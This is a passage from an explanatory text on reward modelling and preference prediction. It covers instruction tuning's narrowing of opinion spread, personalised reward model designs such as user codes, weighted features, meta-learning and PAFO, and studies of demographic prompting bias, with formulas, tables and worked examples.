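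Christian and colleagues traced the difference back to the language models. Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B showed the same pattern in the probabilities they gave to agency and communion words, both before and after instruction tuning. The researchers also compared pairs of instruction-tuned models directly. If a word has probability $p$ under Gemma and $q$ under Llama, its score is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)(\ln q - \ln p)$$

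The logarithms measure how much more likely Llama is than Gemma to use the word, and the first factor excludes words that neither model would use. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, and the gap generally grew with model size.

To see whether preference data could remove the difference, they trained their own reward models from the two small models, using the same data and settings for both. In a run on about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed early but stopped changing about a third of the way through, before it had closed. Across runs of different sizes, the gap weakened substantially only with roughly 100,000 pairs or more. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen favoured communion even more than the one built on Gemma, and its gap with Llama persisted in the largest run, which used 106,000 pairs. Two reward models from another team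 still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs, but that team's method deliberately preserves some of the original language model, which may also preserve its values.

These results show that the starting model's influence can persist through a lot of human feedback, but not how often it changes a verdict. The experiments scored single words, and two reward models could score "love" and "freedom" differently while choosing the same reply to nearly every ordinary request. The language models involved are also much less capable than current ones.

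### What instruction tuning does to the spread of views

A base model learns to predict text by many different writers, so it has to spread its probability over the different things they might say. Instruction tuning usually starts by showing the model one approved answer to each request, and the loss is lowest when that answer gets all the probability. Reward training then multiplies the odds of answers that score well. As a result, the model can give nearly all its probability to one or two answers, even on questions that divide people.

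*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) shows how strongly predictions can move toward the majority. The researchers told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and it answered A in all 200 calls. They also gave it pairs of demographic personas and OpinionQA questions, 50 times each, and 57% of the pairs produced the same answer every time. Repeating an answer is fine if the persona describes Tom, who has only one view to predict, but it is a failure if the persona stands for everyone of a certain age, race and party.

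The problem grew with each stage of instruction training. For OLMo 2, an open model whose developers released every stage, the distance between the requested and actual distributions (0 is a perfect match) was 0.24 for the base model and 0.32, 0.41 and 0.44 after the three later stages. Extra training on code and other ordinary text didn't have this effect on Qwen2.5.

*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) gives direct evidence on people's views from 10,000 answers to the World Values Survey in 12 countries. Each persona described one respondent's demographics and general outlook.

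| Model | Accuracy | Spread, relative to people's |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 50.3% | 1.22 |
| After supervised instruction tuning (Tulu 3) | 51.2% | 0.59 |
| After preference training | 49.7% | 0.64 |
| After final reinforcement learning | 50.6% | 0.60 |
| Tulu 3 after preference training, fine-tuned on survey answers | 57.9% | 0.50 |

The first stage of instruction tuning halved the spread of the model's answers and raised accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Always giving each question's most common answer would have scored 52.6%, more than any of the first four models and about the same as GPT-4o, at 52.8%. Raising the randomness of the fine-tuned model's answers hardly changed their spread. But the base model's answers varied more than people's did, and it was no better than the fine-tuned model at predicting who held which view, so not all of its wider spread reflected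 real disagreement.

Instruction tuning doesn't seem to erase what a model has learned about the range of opinion. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to state the percentages for each answer, its error was less than half as large as when they pooled answers from 100 personas. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions on questions about the economy. When playing respondents, the base models came closer to the human distribution in all 21 comparisons, but the tuned versions were generally better at stating the percentages. The tuned versions also exaggerated the differences between groups, though they produced too little variety overall. One possible explanation, which the researchers raise but don't test, is that a tuned model plays an assistant who is playing a respondent.

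A narrow spread isn't inevitable either. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small instruction-tuned models on answers from three surveys. Before fine-tuning, two answers to the same prompt from three of the models typically matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as two people's answers did. With enough human data, all four models came close to the human rate. Ziaei's fine-tuning narrowed the spread, perhaps because it used preference training and because the test questions weren't in the training data. Even with a realistic spread, a model can give the wrong answers for particular people, as Ahn and colleagues found with fine-tuned digital twins.

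### Flattened groups and outsiders' descriptions

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compares free-text answers from people and language models. The researchers recruited 3,200 Americans and covered 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. They asked four models from 2023, including GPT-4, the same questions and told them to speak from the perspective of, for example, a Black woman living in America. For each question and identity, they collected 100 answers from people and 100 from each model.

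The models' answers varied less than people's for nearly every group and on nearly every measure. A set of 100 answers from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 tended to fall into only three of five categories. Models asked about life as a non-binary person often wrote about others ignoring their pronouns, while non-binary participants described more varied experiences, including using "he" as well as "they". When GPT-4's randomness was raised, its text turned into nonsense before its answers became as varied in meaning as people's.

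Wang and colleagues attribute the flattening to training that rewards the most likely text. That can't be the whole explanation, because the loss in such training is lowest when the model reproduces the full distribution of what people write, including rarer answers. The results for base models also suggest that instruction tuning is a larger cause.

They also found a different kind of error, in which the persona moves the answer a long way but to the wrong place. They asked people outside each group to answer as if they belonged to it. When the models described what it is like to have a given identity in America, their answers resembled these imitations more than the group's own answers in 18 of 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision, 16 for non-binary people and 23 for White people. One model, playing someone with impaired vision, began its view on immigration by mentioning that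 it couldn't see the border. A likely reason for the resemblance is that outsiders often write the text that names a group, while members seldom state their identity when they write. Using a name such as Darnell Pierre instead of the label "Black man" often brought the answers closer to those of Black participants.

On tasks closer to a model judge's work, such as deciding whether a message is toxic, the models' answers were no closer to outsiders' than to members'. The personas barely changed those answers, so a model judge may be at greater risk from personas that have too little effect than from ones that mislead it.

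### When moving toward the average is right

Moving a prediction toward the average, which statisticians call shrinkage, is often the best thing to do. Suppose people's general harshness, measured as a stable deviation from the item mean, has a variance of 100, and each rating adds noise with a variance of 300. The best estimate of Tom's harshness after $n$ ratings is

$$\frac{n}{n+3} \times \text{his average deviation so far}$$

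If a person's ratings average 40 points below the item mean, the estimate is 10 points below that mean after one rating, 20 after three and 36 after 27. A judge that predicted the full 40 points after one rating would be fitting mostly noise.

For the same reason, good predictions should vary less than people's answers do. If the predictions get each item's mean right, their average squared error is lowest when the ratio of their standard deviation to people's equals the correlation between predicted and actual deviations from those means. GPT-4.1's predictions in the Megastudy varied less than people's answers, but still too much by this standard.

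Ignoring the person can be right when people agree. Barreto and colleagues show that, in this case, a reward model that can tell users apart gains nothing and may need more data to do as well as one that can't. Fröhling and colleagues similarly expect personas to help on questions that divide people and add noise on questions that don't. This remains a hypothesis, because they also cite two text-labelling studies in which personas worked better when people agreed.

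The statistical argument supports shrinking predictions toward the average of the relevant people, but a model's default isn't the average of any group of people. A judge that starts from the default can be wrong in the same direction about everyone, as in the trust game, and collecting more predictions won't cancel that error.

The model should also give the average less weight as it gets more information about the person. But Peng and colleagues' twins changed little when the record grew from 14 answers to 500, even though Ahn and colleagues' regression showed that the records contained usable information the twins had not used.

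Shrinkage toward the majority makes sense for individual guesses but misleads when the guesses are combined. Suppose 1,000 people split 70:30 in favour of A over B, and a judge has no information about any of them. Its best guess for each person is A, so its 1,000 verdicts make the preference for A look unanimous. A reward model trained on them would keep widening the score gap between A and B past 0.85, the gap that matches a 70:30 split, because no finite gap fits a unanimous vote. A judge that reported a 70% probability of A for each person would avoid this and be no less accurate.

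The 70% accuracy figure also doesn't show how the errors are distributed across people. If everyone is in the 30% minority equally often, the judge is right about each person 70% of the time. If the same people are in the minority on every item, the judge is wrong about them every time and right about everyone else.

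## Reward models trained to follow one user's preferences

An ordinary reward model gives each reply a single score, so it mispredicts every choice of a rater who always disagrees with the majority. A personalised reward model also takes the rater as an input, so it can score the same reply differently for different raters. It still uses the Bradley-Terry formula to predict which of two replies a rater will prefer, but with that rater's scores. Designs differ in how they represent the rater and in how many of the rater's choices they need.

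### One model each, or one model with a user code

The simplest design trains a separate reward model for each person on that person's choices alone. This keeps other people's preferences from diluting theirs, but the model also has to learn the preferences that people share, such as preferring a correct answer to a wrong one, from one person's choices. That takes far more choices than most people will ever make.

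A shared model can learn the common part from everybody if it also receives a user code, a list of numbers that stands for one person:

$$r(u, y) = f(y, e_u)$$

Here $y$ is the reply and $e_u$ is the code for user $u$. The crudest version just writes an ID number into the prompt. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, describe a better one that learns the codes during training. It uses each of Tom's choices twice, once with his own code and once with a generic code $e_0$ that everyone shares:

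$$\text{loss} = -\alpha \ln P(\text{choice} \mid e_{\text{Tom}}) - (1-\alpha) \ln P(\text{choice} \mid e_0)$$

The second term captures what people generally like, which gives the model a reasonable fallback for a new user. But that user has no code of their own until someone trains one. Two other methods avoid this step by working from a few of the user's choices. Variational preference learning uses a second network to turn those choices into a code. Group preference optimisation uses a small network that takes the earlier choices as input alongside the new pair. This is similar to putting examples in a prompt, except that the network has already been trained on the same task for many other people.

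### Shared features with personal weights

A third design splits the score into qualities of the reply and the weight that each person gives them:

$$r(u, y) = w_u \cdot \phi(y) = w_{u,1}\phi_1(y) + w_{u,2}\phi_2(y) + \dots$$

The features $\phi$ are the same for everyone, and only the weights $w_u$ are personal. In the version by Barreto and colleagues, training finds the features that best explain the raters' choices, so developers don't have to choose them and raters don't have to be able to name them.

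Suppose there are two features, balance and directness, and three replies to the question about God. Ruth's weights are 2 for balance and 1 for directness. Tom's are 1 and 3.

| Reply | Balance | Directness | Ruth's score | Tom's score | Score with averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: lays out both sides | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 1.55 |
| B: both sides, then a view | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.75 |
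| C: a blunt answer | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.9 | 2.10 |

Ruth ranks the replies A, B, C and Tom ranks them C, B, A, although both like balance and directness. A model that used the average of their weights, 1.5 and 2, would rank the replies in Tom's order for both of them, because his weights are more lopsided.

To add a new user, the developer keeps the features fixed and fits only the weights. This is ordinary logistic regression, which has a single best solution that is easy to compute. Each choice the user makes narrows down the weights. If somebody prefers C to A, then 0.8 times their directness weight probably exceeds 0.7 times their balance weight, which fits Tom but not Ruth. With only a few features, a few dozen choices can be enough.

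The design assumes that a person's tastes follow a pattern across questions, as when Tom marks down hedging wherever it appears. Ahn and colleagues found that most of the stable variation in people's survey answers was specific to the question, and personal weights can capture that variation only if it follows such a pattern. If Tom dislikes a reply because of a joke and none of the features measures humour, no set of weights will predict his dislike.

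### Learning a good starting point

Three or four choices are too few to fit weights from scratch. Meta-learning trains the starting weights so that a small adjustment is enough to make them work well. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces meta reward modelling, which applies meta-learning to the weighted-feature design.

Training repeats two steps. The inner step takes one user, starts from the shared weights $w_0$, and moves them a little to fit a small sample of that user's choices:

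$$w_u = w_0 - \eta \nabla L(w_0;\ \text{sample})$$

$L$ is the usual Bradley-Terry loss and $\eta$ is the step size. The outer step tests $w_u$ on the same user's other choices and changes both $w_0$ and the features so that the adjusted weights would have predicted those choices better. This step counts users more heavily when the adjusted weights still predict their choices poorly, so the majority of users, whose choices are easy to predict, can't dominate it.

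In the two-feature example, one choice is enough to reverse the model's prediction. With the averaged weights, the model gives C a 63% chance of beating A for any user. If Ruth then chooses A, an inner step with $\eta = 1$ moves her weights from 1.5 and 2 to about 1.94 and 1.49, and the model now gives A a 54% chance. Tom's choice of C would have moved his weights the other way, and by less, because the model already gave C the higher probability.

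### Many raters or many choices from each

Barreto and colleagues also worked out how the reliability of the training data depends on the number of raters, $m$, and the number of choices from each, $n$. For any fixed model, the gap between its average loss in the data and its average loss in the whole population is, with probability $1-\delta$, at most roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{m}\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n} + V_{\text{between}}\right)}$$

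(This omits a smaller term that shrinks faster as $m$ grows.) $V_{\text{within}}$ is how much the loss varies between choices by the same person, and $V_{\text{between}}$ is how much the average loss varies between people. Collecting more choices from each rater shrinks only the $V_{\text{within}}$ term. With 40 raters, like the InstructGPT contractors, the $V_{\text{between}}$ term stays the same size however many choices each rater makes.

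Under the formula, the best use of a fixed budget is therefore to collect one choice from each of as many people as possible. But the formula covers only sampling error, and a single choice reveals very little about a person's own weights. A weighted-feature model partly avoids this trade-off because it can learn its features from many people and then needs a longer list of choices only from the person it is adapting to.

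In their main experiments, the researchers simulated users who each liked or disliked 13 properties of a reply, such as its length or its number of adverbs. Given ten choices from each of 500 new users, the model correctly predicted about 70% of their other choices. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, with the same ten choices in the prompt, did no better than chance, perhaps because a liking for adverbs is so unlike the preferences people write about. Personal weights also failed when the researchers added them to features from a model trained without distinguishing between raters. It seems that a model learns features that separate people only if the training data records who made each choice.

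### Eight methods on three datasets

Dong and colleagues compared eight methods, building most of them on the small open model Llama 2 7B. Only one of their three datasets contains choices made by people.

| Dataset | Users | Pairs with any disagreement | Each user's agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | Six simulated users with preset tastes | 100% | 51–59% |
| Reddit TL;DR | Five human annotators comparing summaries | 49% | 81–87% |
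| PersonalLLM | Eight reward models standing in for people | 87% | 33–93% |

The shared model with learned user codes was the most accurate overall. Separate models for each user came second, up to 6% behind, but each user had supplied thousands of choices. The gap between methods reached 36% on P-SOUPS, whose designers gave the users opposite tastes. On the human data, nearly every method, including the ordinary pooled model, did about equally well.

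In this dataset, the majority's choice already matched each annotator's choice 81% to 87% of the time (counting the annotator's own vote), and Dong and colleagues think people are unlikely to be more than 90% consistent with themselves. That leaves only three to nine percentage points for personalisation to add.

Retrieval, which puts the user's three most similar earlier choices in the prompt, was the only method that did badly everywhere, scoring close to chance. The prompt was given to Llama 2 7B, so this is weak evidence against giving examples to a stronger judge.

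For new users, the researchers used PersonalLLM with 30, 100 or 300 choices per person. Group preference optimisation came close to the accuracy of separate models trained on about 100,000 choices each. Using the model of the existing user with the most similar choices barely beat the pooled model.

One PersonalLLM user agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. The pooled model inevitably failed for this user, while a separate model worked well. The shared model with user codes had the best average across users but was only partly successful for this one. Sharing data helps a model learn what Tom has in common with other people, but it can pull his scores towards theirs.

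Dong and colleagues also found that training a reward model on one user's preferences can weaken its other abilities. They took a model that already performed well on tests of safety and reasoning and trained it further on one user's choices at a time. Its performance on those tests hardly changed with the TL;DR annotators but fell by up to 20% with the simulated users. They call this loss the personalisation tax. Some of it may be ordinary forgetting, because the new training contained little that would maintain the old skills. A developer could perhaps avoid that part by mixing the original data back in.

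### Uncommon tastes and PAFO

One odd user out of eight is weak evidence. In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) simulated two larger populations to test whether personalised reward models favour common tastes. The first has 100 users, each of whom almost entirely follows one of ten existing reward models. The second, DSP, has 500 users who each prefer one of five writing styles. Of these users, 60% prefer academic style, 25% prefer business style, and 5% prefer each of the other three.

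A user's support rate measures how widely their preferences were shared. On PersonalLLM, it is the proportion of other users who would make the same choice, averaged over all of the user's pairs. On DSP, it is the share of users with the same favourite style. Accuracy rose steeply with support. For the pooled model on PersonalLLM, ten extra points of support were associated with 7.7 extra points of accuracy. Group preference optimisation did not weaken this link (8.0 points), while learned user codes reduced it to 5.2 points.

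A developer could give the minority's choices more weight in training, but this may lower accuracy for the majority. PAFO (Pareto fairness optimisation) is meant to achieve a Pareto improvement, in which some groups gain and none loses. It starts with a user-code model trained on everybody, which tends to suit the majority. It then trains a copy of this model further on each minority group's choices to produce a specialist for that group. Finally, it trains one model to fit users' actual choices and to reproduce, for every pair, the score gap given by the specialist for that user's group. The finished model needs the user's code and a few earlier choices but no group label.

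| Accuracy | PersonalLLM, minority | PersonalLLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| Group preference optimisation | 34.0% | 88.8% | 33.7% | 78.2% |
| User codes | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| User codes, extra weight on the minority | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

(The minority is the 15% of users with the lowest support in PersonalLLM and the three rare styles in DSP.)

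Most of the improvement for minorities comes from the user codes, which PAFO shares with the simpler methods in the two rows above it, and PAFO's own contribution is smaller. On the PersonalLLM minority, which has 15 users with 20 test choices each, PAFO made 225 correct predictions and extra weighting made 220. On DSP, PAFO led by 26 correct predictions out of 1,500, and extra weighting lowered the majority's accuracy by two points while PAFO did not lower it. These two tests give good support to the claim that nobody loses.

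PAFO also leaves much of the problem unsolved. A model trained only for the PersonalLLM minority reached 86.7% on those users, but only 74.5% on everyone else. Every user in the test had already supplied 20 choices for training, so the experiment doesn't show whether PAFO would help a new user with unusual tastes.

### A judge that has to guess the criteria

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test built from 2,830 questions that people posted on the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites. Each question comes from a different person and has a list of what that person wanted from an answer, drawn from their longer description of the problem. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one reply that met these criteria and one that avoided them, and a reward model has to score the first higher. The criteria reflect real people's needs, but nobody asked those people to choose between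 the replies.

No model reached 76% in any of the three subject areas. Gemini 3 Flash itself did best, with 72.4% on arts and entertainment, 75.9% on lifestyle and 75.5% on society and culture. Larger models were not reliably better. On society and culture, the 7-billion-parameter version of InternLM2, an open family of reward models, scored 75.0%, while the 20-billion-parameter version scored 67.1%.

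These scores are easy to misread because, in the main test, the models received no information about the user and could only pick the reply that seemed better in general. They beat chance because personal criteria often overlap with ordinary good sense, and probably also because the replies differed slightly in other ways. Human annotators rated the preferred replies at about 4.9 out of 5 for general helpfulness and the others at about 4.4. Even a simple classifier that used only the frequency of words like "the" and "of" picked the right reply 61% to 65% of the time.

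Putting ten of the person's past questions into the prompt generally lowered accuracy. When the researchers instead trained a separate model to turn those questions into a list of likely criteria and gave the judge that list, accuracy recovered and often rose above the original level. Given the person's true criteria, Gemini 3 Flash was right 98% to 99% of the time, so the difficulty lies in working out Tom's standards from his past questions rather than in applying them.

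Ma and colleagues also checked whether a high score on their benchmark means that a reward model will improve a chatbot. They used each of six reward models to choose the best of 16 replies and to train a small chatbot. The rank correlations between benchmark score and performance in these two uses were 0.26 and 0.37, which could easily arise by chance with six models. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score came second in both uses.

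### The Habermas Machine

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, which has used predictions of individual preferences to help small groups of real people write a joint statement on a divisive political question. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher known for his work on public debate.

Each participant first writes their opinion in private. A language model uses all the opinions to draft several possible group statements. A personal reward model then uses each participant's opinion to predict how they would rank the drafts. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings, and the group sees the winner. Participants write criticisms of it, and the system repeats these steps with the criticisms added.

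Both models are versions of Chinchilla, an earlier language model from Google DeepMind. The researchers trained them on data from participants who wrote opinions and then judged draft statements. The drafting model learned from statements that participants rated highly, and the reward model learned to match each participant's preferences among the drafts.

Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of a human mediator 56% of the time and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were also less divided after the discussion than before it. The winning statements followed the majority's position but included dissenting views. A virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British public gave similar results. In total, 5,734 people took part.

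The 56% reflects both the drafting and the predictions, so it doesn't measure how accurately the reward model predicted individual preferences. A very good drafting model could have won with mediocre predictions, particularly since all the drafts aimed at agreement and few would have appalled anyone. The system has two advantages over most personalised judges. It uses each person's opinion on the question at issue, which is much closer to the judgement being predicted than a list of their past questions on other subjects. Participants also read the winning statement, so they can object if the model was wrong about what they would accept.

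### Real users and simulated ones

Comparing a personalised model with a pooled one on the same users shows most directly what personalisation adds. Cai and colleagues made this comparison with real people for meta reward modelling. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) did the same for a reward model that writes out its reasoning. The model uses three of a user's earlier choices to write a description of the user and a weighted list of criteria, then scores each reply against the list. The last two rows cover the simulated populations in PAFO.

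| Users | Pooled model | Personalised model |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM, 1,287 people (Cai and colleagues) | 64.4% | 65.3% |
| Reddit TL;DR, 40 annotators (Cai and colleagues) | 67.8% | 69.6% |
| PRISM, 720 people, selected data (Zhang and colleagues) | 63.3% | 65.3% |
| Chatbot Arena, 131 people, selected data (Zhang and colleagues) | 67.2% | 72.7% |
| PersonalLLM, 100 simulated users (Zhao and colleagues) | 83.2% | 88.7% |
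| DSP, 500 simulated users (Zhao and colleagues) | 71.7% | 78.1% |

On PRISM the gain is one or two points. Zhang and colleagues used a subset that other researchers had filtered for difficult pairs on which tastes matter, so the two 65.3% figures match only by coincidence. The small gain that Cai and colleagues found is partly due to their best version starting from a newer reward model than the pooled model does. When both start from the same older model, meta reward modelling scores 64.9%, half a point above the pooled model. None of the five other personalisation methods they ran on PRISM beat the pooled model, though three came within a point of it. Accuracy was also about the same for people in the training data as for new people, which suggests that the models had learned little about anyone in particular.

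Cai and colleagues report accuracy of only about 38% for the worst-served tenth of PRISM users, even though their method gives extra weight to difficult users. Luck could produce much the same figure even if the model doesn't have these users' tastes backwards. PRISM users have about six conversations each, half of which went into the test. If a model were exactly 65% accurate for every user and each user had ten independent test pairs, the unluckiest tenth would average about 37%.

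P-GenRM gives better evidence that a model can use a real person's history. It can write several lists of criteria for the same user and average the scores, and can also include scores from similar users' lists. With 16 lists for the user and eight from similar users, accuracy on PRISM rose from 65.3% to 68.1%. With only the eight lists from similar users, it fell to 57.7%. So the user's own choices contain information that similar users' choices don't, though some of it may be about the topic, because some of the user's choices may come from the same conversation.

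P-GenRM's overall lead over the pooled model is harder to interpret. It scored 57.1% on PRISM after learning to imitate evaluations written by OpenAI's o3. The rest of its score came from further training on PRISM users' choices, which teaches a model what those users generally like as well as how to infer a user's preferences from their history.

Zhang and colleagues also sorted the PRISM data into 50 groups and averaged the accuracy so that small groups counted as much as large ones. P-GenRM scored 65.2%, almost the same as its ordinary average, and individual groups ranged from 58% to 75%. A larger pooled model's accuracy fell from 63.4% to 60.6% when groups were weighted equally. P-GenRM's result is encouraging, but the groups are clusters of preference descriptions that P-GenRM itself wrote, not demographic groups, and people whose preferences it described wrongly could have ended up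 in the wrong cluster.

Simulated users are easier to follow because each one applies a single fixed rule to every question and never makes contradictory choices. The rule is often a weighted sum of a few scores, which is the form a weighted-feature model assumes. The designers can also choose how much the users disagree and collect as many choices as they need. In Dong and colleagues' comparison, group preference optimisation nearly matched the best possible result for new simulated users, but on PRISM it scored 64.2%, slightly below the pooled model.

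The experiments with simulated users show that the methods can recover personal tastes when those tastes are consistent and the data are plentiful, but not how consistent real tastes are. Dong and colleagues' figure of 90% is a guess, so nobody knows how much of the remaining third on PRISM is noise and how much a better model could learn.

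## Which groups are predicted worse, and whether naming the group helps

If Tom has never rated a chatbot's reply, a developer may know only his age, gender, race and education. Demographic prompting puts these facts in the prompt and tells the model to answer as someone in that demographic group. Researchers usually compare the model's answer with the ratings of everyone in the group who judged the same text, so they test how well the model predicts the group's ratings and only indirectly how well it predicts Tom's.

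### Comparing two sets of ratings

Two groups can have the same average rating even if one group's members disagree more with each other. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) gives the example of a Reddit comment that swears about old men telling women what to do with their bodies. Four women rated its offensiveness 1, 1, 3 and 5 out of 5, and four men rated it 2, 2, 3 and 3. Both groups average 2.5, but the women's ratings are much more spread out.

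The earth mover's distance captures this difference. It measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. On a five-point scale you can calculate it from running totals. If $P_k$ is the probability that the judge gives to ratings of $k$ or lower, and $Q_k$ is the share of the group that gave such ratings, then

$$\text{EMD} = \sum_{k=1}^{4} |P_k - Q_k|, \qquad \text{score} = 1 - \frac{\text{EMD}}{4}$$

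The largest possible distance is 4, when the judge is certain of a 1 and everyone in the group answers 5. A perfect match scores 1. This is the calculation for Llama 3.1 70B when the prompt told it to answer as a woman:

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women's ratings | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Llama's prediction | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Women, running total | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |
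| Llama, running total | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1 | 1 |
| Gap | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0 |

The gaps add up to 1.30, which gives a score of about 0.67. Without the profile, Llama would have scored 0.64 against the same four women, so the profile helped slightly. But it moved Llama's average rating from 3.5 to 1.2, well below the women's 2.5. When the prompt told Llama to answer as a man, its score against the men rose from 0.76 to 0.91.

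### Whose ratings the default resembles

Occhipinti and colleagues ran this comparison on 23 open-weight models from five families, ranging from 4 billion to 70 billion parameters. Eleven were base models, 11 were the instruction-tuned versions of the same models, and one was available only in instruction-tuned form. For the human data, 971 people gave 43,402 ratings of how intimate tweets were, how offensive Reddit comments were, and how polite work emails were.

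With no profile in the prompt, the models were generally closest to White, college-educated raters. On average, scores were 0.089 higher for White raters than for Black raters with base models, and 0.047 higher with instruction-tuned ones. Multiplied by four, these gaps are about 0.36 and 0.19 of a point on the rating scale. Gender made almost no difference. Base models tended to be closest to the oldest raters and instruction-tuned models to the youngest.

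The education result is less stable than the race result. On offensiveness, nine of the 12 instruction-tuned models were closest to people with a high school education or less.

Part of the race gap arises because many texts had only one Black or Asian rater, and a single rating is hard to match. Suppose a group divides evenly between 2 and 3, and a judge predicts exactly that split. If four members rated the text, the judge will score about 0.95 on average. If only one did, the recorded rating is either 2 or 3, and the same prediction scores 0.875. That difference is almost as large as the race gap for base models.

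To correct for this, the researchers repeated the comparison with one randomly chosen rater from each group. The gaps for base models shrank substantially, and a few reversed. The race gaps for instruction-tuned models also shrank, but all of them stayed closer to White raters. The bias therefore seems real in those models, though smaller than in the original comparison.

Sun, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments*, found bias in the same direction in nine mostly older models, including GPT-4. On politeness, all nine models' answers were closer to White raters' than to Black or Asian raters'. On offensiveness, most showed the same pattern, although one small model was slightly closer to Black raters. They compared each model's answer with the group's average rating, and an average based on one or two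 people is noisier than one based on six, so some of this gap, too, comes from having fewer raters in some groups.

Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024) avoided that problem in *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* by comparing GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with individual ratings. Both models were about 0.2 points further from Black raters than from White raters on offensiveness, and about 0.15 points further on politeness. They were also further from older people on offensiveness. But demographics explained little of the variation in the models' errors, and the researchers concluded that neither model had one clear default persona. The largest differences were on politeness, where the models were 0.34 to 0.57 points further from people who hadn't finished high school than from more educated groups, but this comparison rests on 76 of the 11,151 ratings.

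All three studies rely heavily on POPQUORN, a collection of ratings from Americans, so they don't independently confirm one another. Occhipinti and colleagues used 251 of its offensiveness raters. Black people gave about 12% of the offensiveness ratings that Schäfer and colleagues sampled, which suggests that there were only about 30 Black raters.

### What a profile changes

Adding a profile brought 10 of the 11 base models closer to the people it described, and on average it helped for every group. Among the 12 instruction-tuned models, it helped five, hurt five and made no difference to two.

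Profiles had an average effect close to zero on instruction-tuned models because gains for some groups cancelled out losses for others. They moved these models closer to White people, men, and people with a high school or college education, and further from Black people, Asian people, women, and people with graduate degrees. The score for Black raters fell the most, by 0.033. On offensiveness it fell by 0.074, or 0.3 of a point on the rating scale, and the scores for Asian raters and for women each fell by 0.035. The profile of a Black woman produced the largest drop of all, 0.087. On politeness, profiles didn't lower the scores for any of the minority groups.

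The loss for Black raters is unlikely to be due to which people happened to take part. When Occhipinti and colleagues resampled both the raters and the models, the estimate stayed between −0.048 and −0.020. The loss grew slightly with a second version of the prompt, in which the model described itself in an interview before rating the text. That version made the average effect negative for every group, including White raters and men, who had benefited under the first version.

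Switching to a base model doesn't solve the problem. Profiles raised base models' scores by only 0.014 on average, while instruction-tuned models already scored 0.077 higher than base models without profiles. Using a bigger model doesn't solve it either, because bigger models matched people better overall but gained no more from profiles than small ones did.

Sun and colleagues found that the effect of naming the group also depends on the model. Asking how offensive a Black person would find a comment raised Mistral 7B's error by 0.31 points and lowered GPT-3.5's by 0.18. But GPT-3.5 failed to give a usable rating for 71% of comments when the prompt mentioned a Black person, compared with 1% when it mentioned no group, so the improvement probably reflects only the comments it did rate. For politeness ratings, naming the group made GPT-4 more accurate for Asian raters and less accurate for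 Black raters.

In *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026), demographic personas were the most erratic of the prompting methods tested and often the worst. They failed for some of the groups they were supposed to represent, including people over 50.

### Real differences and exaggerated ones

A good profile should shift the judge's average rating by as much as the group's actual average differs from everyone else's. This table compares the two differences for instruction-tuned models, with ratings rescaled to 0–1.

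| Group | Offensiveness: real difference | Offensiveness: shift from profile | Politeness: real difference | Politeness: shift from profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 | −0.001 | +0.051 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 | +0.028 | +0.003 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 | −0.027 | +0.029 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 | +0.005 | +0.020 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 | +0.001 | +0.009 |

Black raters found comments somewhat more offensive than average, and with the profile, the models exaggerated this difference by about half. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, but the profile raised the models' ratings by 0.039. Occhipinti and colleagues call this stereotyping because the shifts are closer to a common expectation, that women and Black people take more offence, than to the ratings those people gave.

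Exaggeration alone can't explain why the profile made predictions for Black raters worse. If a model started at the overall human average, 0.052 below Black raters, a rise of 0.080 would bring it closer to them, at 0.028 above. The predictions could get worse if the models already rated comments as too offensive before a group was named. The evidence points that way, since the more a profile raised a model's offensiveness ratings, the worse the match became (correlation −0.93).

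The models' politeness ratings started too low, averaging 0.38 compared with 0.58 for people, so almost any upward shift helped. Only five of the 11 profiles moved the ratings in the direction that group really differed, and the Asian profile moved them the wrong way. Correcting each model's overall level before testing profiles would show more clearly whether a profile adds any information about the group.

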